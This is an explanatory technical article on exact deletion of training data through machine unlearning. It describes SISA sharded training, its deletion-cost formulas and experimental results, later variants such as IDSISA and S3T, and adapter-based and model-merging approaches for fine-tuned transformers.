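# Exact deletion of training data from models partitioned by data source

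## What exact deletion means and why ordinary training prevents it

Exact deletion removes chosen training data from a machine-learning model so that the result is statistically the same as a model trained without those data. It belongs to machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the effect of training data from a trained model. The simplest method is to discard the model and train a new one on the remaining data. Researchers use this as the baseline for judging other methods, but retraining a large language model for every deletion request is usually too expensive. Deletion is cheaper if the builders plan for it before training. They arrange training so that each data source (a document, a publisher, a data owner or a whole domain) affects only one removable part of the model, and later they retrain or discard only that part.

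The demand for deletion comes partly from law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets individuals require companies to erase their personal data, and many machine-learning researchers read that right as covering trained models, though *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes this reading as still under debate. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) also cites disputes over copyright and licences. People can also withdraw their consent. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an email in which UK Biobank, a medical database with half a million participants, told researchers that some participants no longer wanted their data used.

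### How training mixes the data together

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters or weights. In a language model the formula takes in some text and gives a probability for each possible next word. Training consists of finding weights that make the formula's outputs match the training data, and the standard method is gradient descent. The weights start at random values. The training program takes a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then works out the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and moves every weight a small step the other way. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, write the step as

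w(t+1) = w(t) − η · ∂L/∂w, with the gradient taken at w(t) on the batch x(t),

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this for batch after batch, usually in several passes through the data.

A trained model does not store its training data as a file that someone could erase. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) notes that deleting a person's records from the training set does not change the model's parameters unless the model is retrained. Yet the parameters can hold enough information to reproduce parts of the data. The same report cites the recovery of accurate addresses and phone numbers from GPT-2, an early language model.

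So why not keep a log of the updates and reverse the ones that came from the deleted data? The trouble is in the words "taken at w(t)". The gradient depends on where the weights stand, and the weights stand where all the earlier batches put them. A model with a single weight is enough to show what follows. Let w start at 0, and let each training example x pull the weight halfway towards itself:

w ← w + 0.5(x − w)

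Suppose training on x = 4 moves w from 0 to 2, and training on x = 0 then moves it from 2 to 1. The owner of the first example now wants it deleted. Training on x = 0 alone would have left w at 0, but subtracting the first example's logged update of +2 from the final weight gives −1. The log lists the second update, −1, under the retained example, but the deleted example caused it by moving w to 2. Without that move, the second update would have been 0.

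Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) proposed this kind of subtraction for real networks in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*. Their method stores the parameter updates from batches containing sensitive data and undoes them on request. They acknowledge the same flaw. If a model is trained on three batches and the second update is then undone, the result differs from a model trained on only the first and third, because the third update would have been different without the second. They argue that the difference stays small when few batches are affected, which may well be good enough for some purposes but is not exact deletion.

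In the one-weight model, it is still possible to compute the right correction. Each later step halves what the deleted example left behind, so after n further steps the amount to subtract is 2 × 0.5ⁿ, which is 1 when n = 1. Simple linear models have similar formulas. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) shows that a single correction step removes a data point exactly from a least-squares regression. Deep networks have no such fixed factor, because each step's effect on what earlier examples left behind depends on the current weights. Thudi and colleagues approximated the whole chain of updates with a Taylor series. The resulting correction takes little compute and depends only on the initial weights, but it has an error term.

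The order of the training data also affects the final model. Reversing the two examples in the one-weight model gives a final weight of 2 instead of 1. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied how order affects unlearning methods that use only gradients computed on the data to be deleted. They fine-tuned language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied an identical unlearning procedure to one of the datasets. The resulting loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by over 20 percent between orders. For a simplified linear model trained in two stages, they proved that models trained in the two orders diverge exponentially during unlearning by gradient ascent, so they cannot both end up matching one retrained model. Part of the difficulty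 comes from requiring both to match the same model, since retraining in a different order would presumably give a different model as well. The result also does not cover methods that use the retained data or methods that change the training process in advance, as partitioned models do.

### The definition

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives the definition that most later work on partitioned models uses. Training a model on a dataset D plus some added data d, and then unlearning d, produces a probability distribution over possible models, because training involves chance. Training on D alone, by the same training procedure, produces another distribution. The unlearning procedure succeeds when the two distributions are identical. Ginart and colleagues state the same requirement as equality in distribution between the model after deletion and the model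 trained on the remaining points.

Exact deletion compares distributions of models because retraining without the data can produce many different models, even though the owner of the data cares about the one in use. The initial weights and the order of the batches are random. Thudi and colleagues note that even the same initial weights and the same sequence of data can produce different final weights, because of numerical instabilities in computer arithmetic. If the definition required equality with one particular retrained model, even a second model correctly retrained without the data would fail to meet it.

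The one-weight model also shows the converse problem. Suppose the retained examples are 0 and 2, in random order. Training on 0 and then 2 gives w = 1, while training on 2 and then 0 gives w = 0.5. Retraining therefore gives each value with probability one half. But training on 4 and then 0 also gave w = 1, so someone who inspects a model with w = 1 cannot tell whether the 4 was in the training set.

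For real networks, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) develops this into what it calls forging, in which carefully chosen points from a different dataset produce approximately the same gradient step. A set of weights therefore does not always identify the data used to train it. Evidence of deletion has to come from the training procedure, as Bourtoule and colleagues acknowledge. They offer the data owner a training algorithm that, if implemented correctly, guarantees that the two distributions match, but the owner still has to trust the implementation.

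The definition compares a model with one produced by the same training procedure on less data, so a partitioned model has to match a partitioned model trained without the deleted source. It does not have to match a monolithic network, in which all parameters are trained on all the pooled data, and it may well be less accurate than one. A procedure that ignored its data and always returned the same weights would also satisfy the definition, so exact deletion does not guarantee a useful model. This is why Bourtoule and colleagues list comparable accuracy and reduced unlearning time as separate goals.

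The definition can also cover stored by-products of training that users never see. Ginart and colleagues count these as part of the model, so under their definition a saved checkpoint that reflects the deleted data must also be deleted.

### Weaker guarantees

Approximate unlearning adjusts the trained model until it behaves roughly as if it had not seen the data. Formal versions require the two distributions to be close rather than identical, which Yoon and colleagues write in general form as a limit on the distance between them. In the most common version, exact deletion is the special case where both tolerance parameters are zero (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). Few methods come with a proof that the distributions are even close. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) observes that most current work tests closeness by experiment. Here "approximate unlearning" means the methods that lack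 such a proof.

Even a model very close to the retrained one can reveal that a deleted record was used in training. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear regression in which each training record has its own weight, which is zero if the record was absent from training and non-zero if it was present. Shrinking that weight to nearly zero brings the model very close to the retrained one by any ordinary measure of distance, but anyone who looks at the weight can still see that the record was there.

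Their remedy, certified removal, bounds what an observer can infer. For any set of possible models, the probability that training followed by removal produces a model in that set, divided by the probability that training without the record does, must lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε. With ε = 0.1, any outcome can be at most about 10.5 percent more likely in one case than in the other. For linear classifiers, Guo and colleagues add a random term to the training objective, then remove most of the record's influence with one correction step. The noise from the random term hides the rest. The guarantee is proven, but some influence may remain, and the worst-case bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of removals. For deep networks, the method also needs features learned from public data or with differential privacy, and Bourtoule and colleagues point out that it gives no guarantee for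 the public data.

Differential privacy gives a similar guarantee, but during the original training. It requires that changing any one record alter the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. No single record has much influence on the model, so nobody has to ask for deletion. But ε must be greater than zero for the model to learn anything. If ε were zero, changing one record would leave the distribution of models unchanged. The whole dataset could then be replaced one record at a time without changing that distribution, so the model would be independent of its data.

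Guo and colleagues conclude that differentially private training counts as certified removal at the same ε, with no further action. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this approach for their purpose because they require a deleted point to have no influence at all. The two groups disagree about whether leaving a very small influence satisfies the duty to delete, which is not a mathematical question.

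Exact deletion does not provide privacy. Ginart and colleagues remark that even an operation that publishes the entire dataset could support deletion. The guarantee applies only to the model after removal. It does not undo what the model revealed while the data were in it, or make the remaining records any less exposed.

### What a partition makes possible

The one-weight model can be changed so that each source has its own weight. Source A holds the example 4 and source B holds the example 0. Both weights start at 0 and train separately, which gives 2 for A and 0 for B. The model answers with the average of whatever weights it has, which is 1, the same answer the pooled model gave. Deletion is now easy because removing A's weight leaves a model that answers 0, exactly as if it had trained on B alone.

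Suppose each part of a model is trained on one source in a separate run, with its own random choices, and a fixed rule combines the parts. Deleting data from one source doesn't affect how the other parts were trained, so they already have the distribution they would have had without the deleted data. Only the affected part needs to be handled, and there are two ways to do this.

When a model is partitioned by data source, its builders can remove an example's influence by retraining the part trained on that example's source, using the source's remaining data. Ginart and colleagues call this principle modularity. Particular parameters depend only on particular portions of the data, so a deletion requires recomputing only those parameters. Bourtoule and colleagues' sharded training works this way, with separate models trained on disjoint parts of the dataset.

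The builders can also drop the part altogether, which needs no training. The simplest case is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its examples and compares them with an input only when it has one to classify. Ginart and colleagues call this laziness, and it means that deleting an example only requires removing it from the store. If a part has its own weights, dropping it suits requests that cover the whole source. Suppose a publisher withdraws one article and the builders discard everything trained on that publisher's work. The article's influence is gone, but the result matches a model trained without any of the publisher's work. To match a model trained without only that article, they would have to retrain the part on the publisher's remaining work.

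Both routes work only if no information from the deleted data has reached the parts that stay. Bourtoule and colleagues require "no flow of information" between their separately trained models, and the two-weight example shows why. If B's weight starts from A's finished value of 2 instead of from 0, training on B's example takes it to 1. Removing A's weight then leaves a model that answers 1, while a model that never had A would answer 0, so half of A's effect remains in B's weight.

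Besides starting weights, data can influence other models through gradients exchanged during training or a combining rule that itself learns from the data. Bourtoule and colleagues decided against a small controller model that would learn how much weight to give each of the others, because the gain in accuracy was modest and a deletion might require retraining the controller too. Settings such as the learning rate can also carry a trace of deleted data if someone chose them by looking at results on that data; their comparison holds such settings fixed. A shared starting model doesn't affect the guarantee as long as it never trained on anything that might need deleting, since its training data lies outside the removable parts.

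All this has to be in place before training begins. A finished monolithic network has no part that depends on only one source, and Bogen and colleagues note that these procedures cannot be added afterwards to models trained without them, such as Llama 3 405B. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge sharded training rarely practical for modern language models because it needs specialised training pipelines and extra storage. This objection does not affect the guarantee of exact deletion.

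### Deleting a record and deleting what it contains

Exact deletion removes a record's contribution to the model, but the model may still arrive at the information in the record some other way. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a model may still produce a phone number after every record containing it has been deleted, using what it has learned about other phone numbers and about numbers in general. Likewise, an image model retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something much like him. Bogen and colleagues therefore prefer the term "structural removal" to the usual "exact unlearning", which could suggest that a method can perfectly unlearn anything. Other sources may also contain the same fact, in which case a model that has correctly deleted one source should still be able to state the fact.

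Exact deletion may also remove more than a record's own content, because the model may have learned more than that from it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions generated by another company's system, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. Making the model refuse the problems in that dataset would leave the improvement in place. Exact deletion would remove whatever part of the improvement a model trained without the solutions would lack, even if the developer would rather keep it.

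## SISA: separate classifiers trained on separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated) training for classifiers, which give each input a label from a fixed list, such as the digit shown in a photograph of a house number. The service provider, meaning the organisation running the model, trains several classifiers on separate parts of the data and combines their answers. To delete a record, it retrains only the classifier that used the record, and often repeats only part of that classifier's training.

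### The four parts of the method

The provider divides the N training records into S shards, with each record in exactly one shard. If nobody knows in advance who will ask for deletion, Bourtoule and colleagues see no better strategy than splitting the data uniformly at random. The provider then trains a separate model on each shard.

Isolation means that these models exchange nothing during training. Splitting data across machines is also a common way to train a single network faster, but those machines share their updates, so every record can affect every weight.

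Slicing divides each shard into R slices. The provider starts from random weights, trains on the first slice and saves a checkpoint. It then trains from that checkpoint on the first and second slices together, saves another checkpoint, and continues adding slices until the last step covers the whole shard. This works for any model that can resume training from a saved state, including everything trained by gradient descent. Decision trees cannot resume because new data can change the choice of splits, so the provider has to rebuild the tree. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) points out that sharding without slicing still works for them.

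When someone uses the model, the provider runs the new input through all S constituents and aggregates their predictions. The simplest rule is a majority vote over their labels, which ignores how confident each constituent was. Suppose two of three constituents give a picture a 51 percent chance of showing a dog and 49 percent of showing a cat, while the third gives cat 95 percent. The majority vote is dog, but averaging the probabilities gives cat, at 64 percent. Bourtoule and colleagues tested both rules.

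Neither rule has parameters to fit, so a deletion never requires retraining it, as it could with the learned combiner that Bourtoule and colleagues rejected. Untrained rules also work outside classification. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) uses constituents that estimate the answers to database queries, where a vote makes no sense. It adds up the constituents' answers for counts and totals, and for models that generate synthetic records it combines all the samples.

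### One deletion request from start to finish

For example, a provider might split 1,000,000 records into 20 shards of 50,000 records, and each shard into 50 slices of 1,000. Someone then asks the provider to delete a record in slice 30 of shard 7.

The provider looks up the record's shard and slice, which it must have logged at the start, and erases the record from the dataset. The checkpoints saved after steps 30 to 50 of shard 7 reflect the record, so the provider discards them. It then loads the checkpoint from step 29 and repeats steps 30 to 50 with 999 records in slice 30. The new model replaces the old one in the vote, and the other 19 constituents stay as they are. Later steps take longer because they cover more slices, so repeating 21 of the 50 steps takes about 66 percent of the work of the shard's original training, or about 3.3 percent of the work of retraining all 20 shards.

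The result meets the definition of exact deletion because the step-29 checkpoint was saved before the record entered training, and all later training uses only the remaining data. The partition must also be independent of the deleted record. If the provider assigns each record to a shard and slice independently at random, removing one record doesn't change where the others go. If it makes the shards equal in size, a fresh run would rebalance them after the deletion, so the match is exact only if the partition is held fixed. This matters little when shards are random, but more when the partition depends on the records' contents.

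### What deletions cost

Bourtoule and colleagues found that training time grows in proportion to the number of records processed. They therefore measure cost by E[C], the expected number of records in the models that need retraining. If K requests arrive and the provider handles each one immediately, the cost of sharding without slices is

E[C] = (N/S + 1/(2S) − 1)K − K²/(2S).

The main term is K·N/S because each of the K requests requires retraining one classifier on a shard of about N/S records. The small corrections account for the deleted records, which no longer need processing, and for the shards shrinking slightly as requests accumulate.

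A provider can also collect K requests and handle them as a batch, retraining each affected shard once. The chance that all K requests miss a given shard is (1 − 1/S)^K, so the expected cost is

E[C] = N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K.

For 1,000,000 records and 20 shards, the formulas give these results:

| Requests | Handling | Records retrained with 20 shards | Records retrained with one model |
|---|---|---|---|
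| 10 | one at a time | about 500,000 | about 10 million |
| 10 | one batch | about 401,000 | about 1 million |
| 60 | one batch | about 954,000 | about 1 million |

With 20 shards, ten deletion requests handled one at a time take a twentieth of the computation of ten full retrainings. The saving is much smaller in a batch, because a single network needs only one retraining for all ten requests, while the requests hit about eight of the 20 shards on average. Sixty requests hit about 19. When the number of requests K is three times the number of shards S, the chance that a given shard receives no requests is close to e⁻³, or 5 percent, if S is reasonably large. This is why Bourtoule and colleagues find a speed-up in their batch experiments only below about three requests per shard.

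The limit does not apply to requests handled one at a time, where SISA takes about one-twentieth of the compute needed to retrain a single network after each request. But handling 60 requests this way would mean retraining on about 3 million records, three times as many as in one full retraining. SISA therefore helps most when requests are rare or the provider has to act on each one quickly. Bourtoule and colleagues expect them to be rare, citing a rate of around one request per million records from research on Google's experience with the right to be forgotten.

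Slicing saves less than sharding. For a single request, it multiplies the expected cost of retraining the affected shard by

2/3 + 1/(3R).

The factor is 1 with one slice and about 0.67 with 50. The expected gain never exceeds 1.5-fold, and slices beyond about 20 add little, because every deletion requires repeating the last and longest step. If the record is in the last slice, only that step needs repeating, and with 50 slices the gain is 25.5-fold. Bourtoule and colleagues' best-case formula for sharding and slicing together, (R + 1)S/2, gives a 510-fold gain with 20 shards and 50 slices, but the expected gain for one request is only about 30-fold.

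When deletion requests are handled in a batch, retraining a shard has to start from the earliest slice that any request touches. With many slices, slicing avoids an average of a third of a shard's retraining for one request, a sixth for two and a tenth for three.

All these formulas assume that each request concerns one record and is equally likely to fall in any shard. Deleting the data of a person whose records lie in many shards takes more retraining, and people who choose what to delete after seeing the model may not choose at random. The formulas also leave out the computation needed to run the model, where every input has to pass through all S constituents. Slicing also requires the provider to store checkpoints, 1,000 of them with 20 shards and 50 slices, though Bourtoule and colleagues argue that disk space is cheaper than computing time and that many providers save checkpoints anyway.

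### Results on purchase records and images

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards and 50 slices on three datasets of different difficulty. They trained a two-layer network on Purchase (shopping records with 600 features each), a small convolutional network on SVHN (photographs of house-number digits) and the much deeper ResNet-50 on ImageNet (photographs of 1,000 kinds of object). In each case they deleted, in one batch, about 0.003 percent of the records and compared the computation required with that of retraining a single network.

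| Dataset | Records | Classes | Requests | Speed-up | Average records per class in each shard | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 250,000 | 2 | 8 | 4.63-fold | 6,250 | under 2 points |
| SVHN | 604,833 | 10 | 18 | 2.45-fold | about 3,000 | under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 1,000 | 39 | 1.36-fold | about 64 | 19.45 points (top-5) |

The speed-up shrinks mostly because the number of requests grows, rather than because the tasks get harder. Deleting the same percentage of a larger dataset means more requests for the same 20 shards. The batch formula gives speed-ups of about 3.0, 1.7 and 1.2 times for 8, 18 and 39 requests, before counting the gain from slicing. On a smaller version of ImageNet with only four requests, the speed-up was 8.01-fold, though accuracy still fell by 16.7 points.

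Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five highest-ranked labels. A single ResNet-50 reached 92.87 percent on ImageNet by this measure. The loss of 19.45 points comes from the run with 39 requests in the table. The average loss in the ImageNet experiments was 16.14 points when the constituents voted by label and 11.77 points when the researchers averaged their probabilities. Averaging made no significant difference on Purchase or SVHN.

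Training one model on a single shard and ignoring the rest of the data also makes deletion fast, and takes much less computation than SISA. Most deletion requests then need no retraining, and the expected amount of retraining is S times lower than with SISA when requests arrive one at a time. Bourtoule and colleagues used this as a second baseline. SISA was consistently more accurate on ImageNet, so the additional constituent models improve accuracy, though not enough to make up for the accuracy lost by splitting the data.

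### Weak learners and the public base model

The accuracy losses depend on how many examples each constituent is trained on. Twenty shards leave thousands of examples per class on Purchase and SVHN but only about 64 on ImageNet. A large network trained on so few examples may overfit and become a weak learner, one that does badly on new examples. Combining the constituents' answers recovers some of the accuracy, but perhaps less than usual, because ensembles normally mix different kinds of model and here every constituent has the same architecture and settings. Even on the simpler tasks, accuracy fell by more than 5 points when there were over 20 shards.

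A more recent experiment shows how much sharding can reduce accuracy. *IDSISA* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) split CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small images in 100 classes, into ten shards, each with about 50 training images per class. The resulting SISA ensemble of ResNet-18 networks was about 21 percent accurate. Zhang and colleagues reached 70.86 percent with a single ResNet-18 trained on the whole training set, though they used different training settings.

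Slicing may add to the problem when data are scarce. Bourtoule and colleagues found that slicing did not reduce accuracy on Purchase and SVHN if they adjusted the number of passes through the data. But *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP* (2022) reports poor results on text tasks for a version of SISA with adapters, small trainable modules added to a language model. With 5 shards, 16 slices and only a portion of the training data, this version did much worse than an ordinary BERT-base model. The paper suggests that the model overfits to each slice because it goes over the slice several times before the checkpoint.

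To help weak learners, Bourtoule and colleagues start every constituent from a model that has already learned general features from public data. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, this was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. With ten shards, the ensemble's accuracy was about 4 points below that of a single model with the same start, and its top-5 accuracy was less than 1 point below. Each constituent still sees few examples of each class, but it no longer has to learn to recognize edges, textures and shapes from them.

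Deleting a CIFAR-100 picture is still exact under this arrangement, but an ImageNet picture has influenced the starting weights of all ten constituents, so removing it would require retraining the base model and then everything built on it. The guarantee therefore does not cover the base model's training data, and someone may still ask for those data to be deleted even though they are public.

### Using known deletion probabilities

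Random shards are a poor choice if the provider can predict who will ask for deletion. If a small group of users is much more likely to ask than everyone else, random assignment spreads them over all the shards, so even a few requests affect many shards. Putting these users together in a few small shards would mean that their requests require retraining only those shards' constituent models.

To assign records to shards, Bourtoule and colleagues sort them by estimated probability of deletion. Starting with the least likely, they fill a shard until its expected number of deletion requests reaches a chosen limit, then begin the next. The shards have similar expected numbers of requests but different sizes, and the smallest ones hold the records most likely to be deleted.

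"Machine Unlearning" tested sharding by expected deletion requests on SVHN, simulating a company with users in three countries. The second country held about 10 percent of the records, but its users were ten times as likely to request deletion as those in the largest country, so it accounted for about half of all expected requests. The procedure produced 19 shards and reduced the expected amount of retraining. Accuracy was 94.4 percent, compared with 95.7 percent for random shards. Rerunning the procedure without a deleted record would shift some of the shard boundaries, so the partition still depends slightly on that record.

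Bourtoule and colleagues warn that grouping people in this way could also make predictions less fair, because people whom a model treats unfairly may be more likely to withdraw their data. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023), a study of how unlearning methods affect fairness, also describes using different groups' deletion probabilities as an easy way to improve these methods' performance.

*Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) applies SISA to requests to delete a whole class of records, dividing the dataset into disjoint shards to confine retraining to particular parts of the model. Zhang and colleagues list several attempts to improve the partition but conclude that the basic trade-off remains. More shards reduce the retraining needed for each deletion but leave more models to train and store, each with less data. In their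 survey, they count only nine papers on exact deletion by retraining, compared with 98 on approximate unlearning without a formal guarantee.

### Influence-based shards and distillation in IDSISA

S K and colleagues designed IDSISA for deletion requests that cover many records at once. In one test, they removed all 5,000 cat images from the training set of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Random assignment puts some cat images in every shard, so SISA has to retrain all ten constituent models.

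IDSISA assigns records to shards by similarity and estimated influence instead of at random. The provider trains a preliminary network on the whole dataset for three passes and uses it to estimate each record's influence, meaning how much the model's predictions would change without that record. It then groups similar records into clusters and tends to place the influential ones in each cluster together. S K and colleagues say that a typical request then affects two to four of ten shards instead of eight or nine, but most of the counts they report are higher. Removing a group of five animal classes from CIFAR-100 affected seven of ten shards, removing 1,000 film reviews from a text dataset affected eight, and each deletion in a series of class deletions affected four to eight.

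The second change is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of others. When a shard's model is retrained, half of its loss measures the error on the shard's remaining data, and the other half measures disagreement with the average output of the unaffected shards' models. This passes on some of what those models have learned. With both changes, test accuracy after the cat deletion was 83.1 percent, compared with 82.3 percent for SISA.

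S K and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "exact". A shard's model is causally exact if the deleted records were never used to produce it, either directly or through another model that had learned from them. It is distributionally exact if it is statistically indistinguishable from a model retrained without those records. They claim only causal exactness for shards retrained with distillation. Bourtoule and colleagues' definition requires distributional exactness, so these shards do not meet it.

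Models with a single weight illustrate the difference. Let shard A hold the examples 8 and 4 and shard B the example 0, with each example again pulling its shard's weight halfway towards itself from a start of 0. If the owner of the 8 asks for its deletion, retraining A on the 4 gives 2, just as a fresh run would. Now suppose the retraining also includes distillation, which pulls A's weight halfway towards B's answer of 0, so that it ends at 1. The 8 played no part in computing that 1, but a fresh run without the 8 would still give 2, because the original training involves no distillation. S K and colleagues measured average differences in output of between 0.008 and 0.013 in the real networks. Their theoretical bound of 0.015 relies on assumptions that do not hold for deep networks and on constants chosen for illustration.

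Distillation also increases the computation needed for later deletion requests. If shard 3 helped to teach shard 5 and someone then deletes a record from shard 3, shard 5 may still carry the record's influence. The provider therefore has to log which shards taught which, then retrain shard 3 and every shard that learned from it, directly or through other shards. S K and colleagues prove that this restores causal exactness after any sequence of requests. In their test of eight successive class deletions, five required retraining shards that held none of the deleted data, and two required retraining all ten shards.

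Turning off distillation does not remove the influence of deleted records on the partition. The preliminary network learned from every record, including those deleted later, and its scores helped decide which shard each remaining record went to. When S K and colleagues recomputed the partition after deleting the cats, 6.2 percent of the remaining pictures moved to a different shard, so a fresh run of IDSISA without the cats would have trained its constituents on different data. They acknowledge this influence and describe it as a convention shared with SISA. But deleted records have no such influence on SISA's random shards, because the assignment does not depend on the records' contents. They also outline a version that would use differential privacy to limit the influence of a deleted record without removing it, but they have not implemented it.

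In the run of eight class deletions, the shards' classifiers also started from the preliminary network's weights instead of random ones, to save computing time. Every classifier had therefore learned indirectly from the whole dataset before the first request arrived, so the models in that experiment were not even causally exact. S K and colleagues note that the shared starting weights do not affect their count of how many shards need retraining, which was the purpose of the experiment.

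The comparison with SISA is also hard to interpret. S K and colleagues report that IDSISA forgets 14 to 91 percent better than SISA, judged by how badly the model does on the deleted data. But SISA already deletes exactly, so a lower score on those data cannot mean that IDSISA has removed more of their influence. On the cat class, they report an accuracy of 18.6 percent for SISA, 12.3 percent for IDSISA and about 10 percent for full retraining, which they treat as the level of random guessing. A classifier that has never seen an example labelled "cat" should almost never predict that label, so all three figures should be close to zero.

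Deleting the cats took 81.2 minutes with IDSISA and 86.7 minutes with SISA, while initially training all ten SISA shards took 59.9 minutes. On those figures, the provider could have deleted the cats exactly, and in less time, by drawing a new random partition and retraining every shard without them.

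## Exact deletion of fine-tuning data in transformers

SISA becomes impractical when each constituent is a large language model. Almost all such models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of similar layers, and they do most of their learning in pretraining, a very long run on a huge collection of text. With 20 shards, a deletion could mean repeating up to a twentieth of that run. Every query would have to run through all 20 models, which would take up about 280 GB if each had seven billion weights. Each model would also have learned from only a twentieth of the text.

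Exact deletion is a much smaller problem if only fine-tuning data must be deletable. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, such as a company's customer emails, to adapt it to a task. Every shard can start from the same fixed pretrained model, and the removable parts only have to hold what fine-tuning adds.

### Adapters as removable parts

An adapter is a small set of new weights added to a pretrained model whose own weights stay frozen. The most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), changes a layer's d × d weight matrix W̄ to

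W = W̄ + XᵀY,

where X and Y each have r rows and d columns, and r is much smaller than d. Training changes only X and Y. If d is 4,096 and r is 16, the frozen matrix has about 16.8 million weights and the adapter about 131,000, less than 1 percent as many. Setting X or Y to zero restores the pretrained layer exactly.

A provider can therefore train one adapter per shard or data source and later retrain or discard it. FlexMoRE, a more recent design, uses adapters as its removable experts. Some approximate methods instead use adapters to suppress knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) trains adapters to suppress knowledge stored in a frozen model, so removing one brings the knowledge back.

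### Switching off layers in S3T

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that SISA interrupts the service, because the provider must retrain a constituent model or run without it. Their method, S3T (Sequence-aware Sharded Sliced Training), handles most deletion requests by switching off adapters, which lets the provider postpone retraining.

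As in SISA, the provider divides the fine-tuning data into shards and slices, trains one model per shard, and combines the models' answers. Unlike in SISA, each slice also gets its own group of layers. For example, with four slices and a 32-layer model, the provider first trains the adapters in the top eight layers on slice 1, with all other adapters switched off. It then freezes the trained adapters and trains those in the next eight layers on slices 1 and 2, continuing downwards until the bottom eight have trained on all four slices. If someone deletes a record from slice 3, the provider switches off the adapters in the bottom 16 layers. The adapters in the top 16 stay on because they never trained on slice 3.

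A deletion from slice 1 would switch off every adapter in that model. The provider therefore trains several versions in advance, each with the slices in a different order:

| Order of slices | Still usable after a deletion from slice 1 | Still usable after another from slice 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | none |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | none |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 |

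After the first deletion, the provider uses the last version, which still has three slices. After the second, the best version has only one, although slices 2 and 4 are intact. An order beginning with 2 and 4 would have kept both. Adding that order and one beginning with 1 and 3 would let the provider use all the intact slices in every case, but it would have to train six versions instead of four. In tests on small images, four orders did almost as well as all 24 possible ones. If some slices are more likely to lose records, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues choose orders that tend to put those slices late.

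The system fails completely once deletions have hit every slice that comes first in some order, in every shard. With m shards, L slices per shard and B orders (B no greater than L), the expected number of requests before this happens is roughly

mL(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(mB)).

For five shards of six slices, the formula gives about 68 deletion requests with one order and 120 with six. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measured 66 and 124 in an experiment with an image model. The adapters for six orders took up 1.26 GB, about as much as the model itself. Using more than L orders would not postpone complete failure, because every slice already comes first in one of the L orders.

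The comparison assumes that SISA, like S3T, does not retrain after each request, and instead returns to the last checkpoint saved before the deleted record entered training. Under this assumption, SISA with five shards of four slices ran out of models after about 40 requests. With 32 slices and eight orders, S3T handled 1.6 times as many requests as SISA. The gain reached 2.3-fold with more shards and threefold with more slices. Over 1,000 deletions on CIFAR-10, including the full retraining needed after each complete failure, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T, and retraining after every request took 25 times as long. However, S3T must train on the extra orders in advance. By the paper's estimate, four orders of four slices take about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary adapter training.

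Before any deletions, S3T is about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used S3T to tune Llama2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, to follow instructions. The model scored 43.6 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 43.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. S3T's largest shortfall was on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, where the model scored 43.0 percent compared with 46.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

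Accuracy falls as deletions switch off more slices. The relative loss stayed below 5 percent on image tasks and was negligible on most of the Llama benchmarks, but it was considerable on some text-classification tasks. The Llama results are less impressive because fine-tuning had improved those models little in the first place. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, S3T had raised Llama2-7B's score only from 76.0 to 77.7. The number of slices is also limited, since each needs enough layers to learn from its data. The accuracy tests used between 4 and 12 slices, far fewer than the 32 in the 1.6-fold comparison.

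Switching off adapters removes all influence of the deleted record, but it also removes the influence of other people's records. With five shards of four slices, the first request takes at least 5 percent of the fine-tuning data out of use. Exact deletion of that record alone still requires retraining on the slice's remaining data.

### Merging fine-tuned models and subtracting one

S3T runs one model per shard for every query, which is feasible for five shards but not for hundreds of users. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, instead combine the models' weights. They fine-tune the same pretrained model separately on each user's data, or on each document, and record the change in each weight as a task vector. The provider adds the average of all the task vectors to the pretrained weights and keeps only this merged model.

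Suppose training on three users' data separately changes one weight by +3, −1 and +1, and the provider averages these changes to get +1. To delete the first user's data, the provider subtracts 3 from the total and divides by two, which gives 0, the average of the other two changes. This is exact apart from rounding errors because each user's training starts from the same pretrained weights and runs separately. Subtracting logged updates fails in pooled training because later updates depend on earlier ones.

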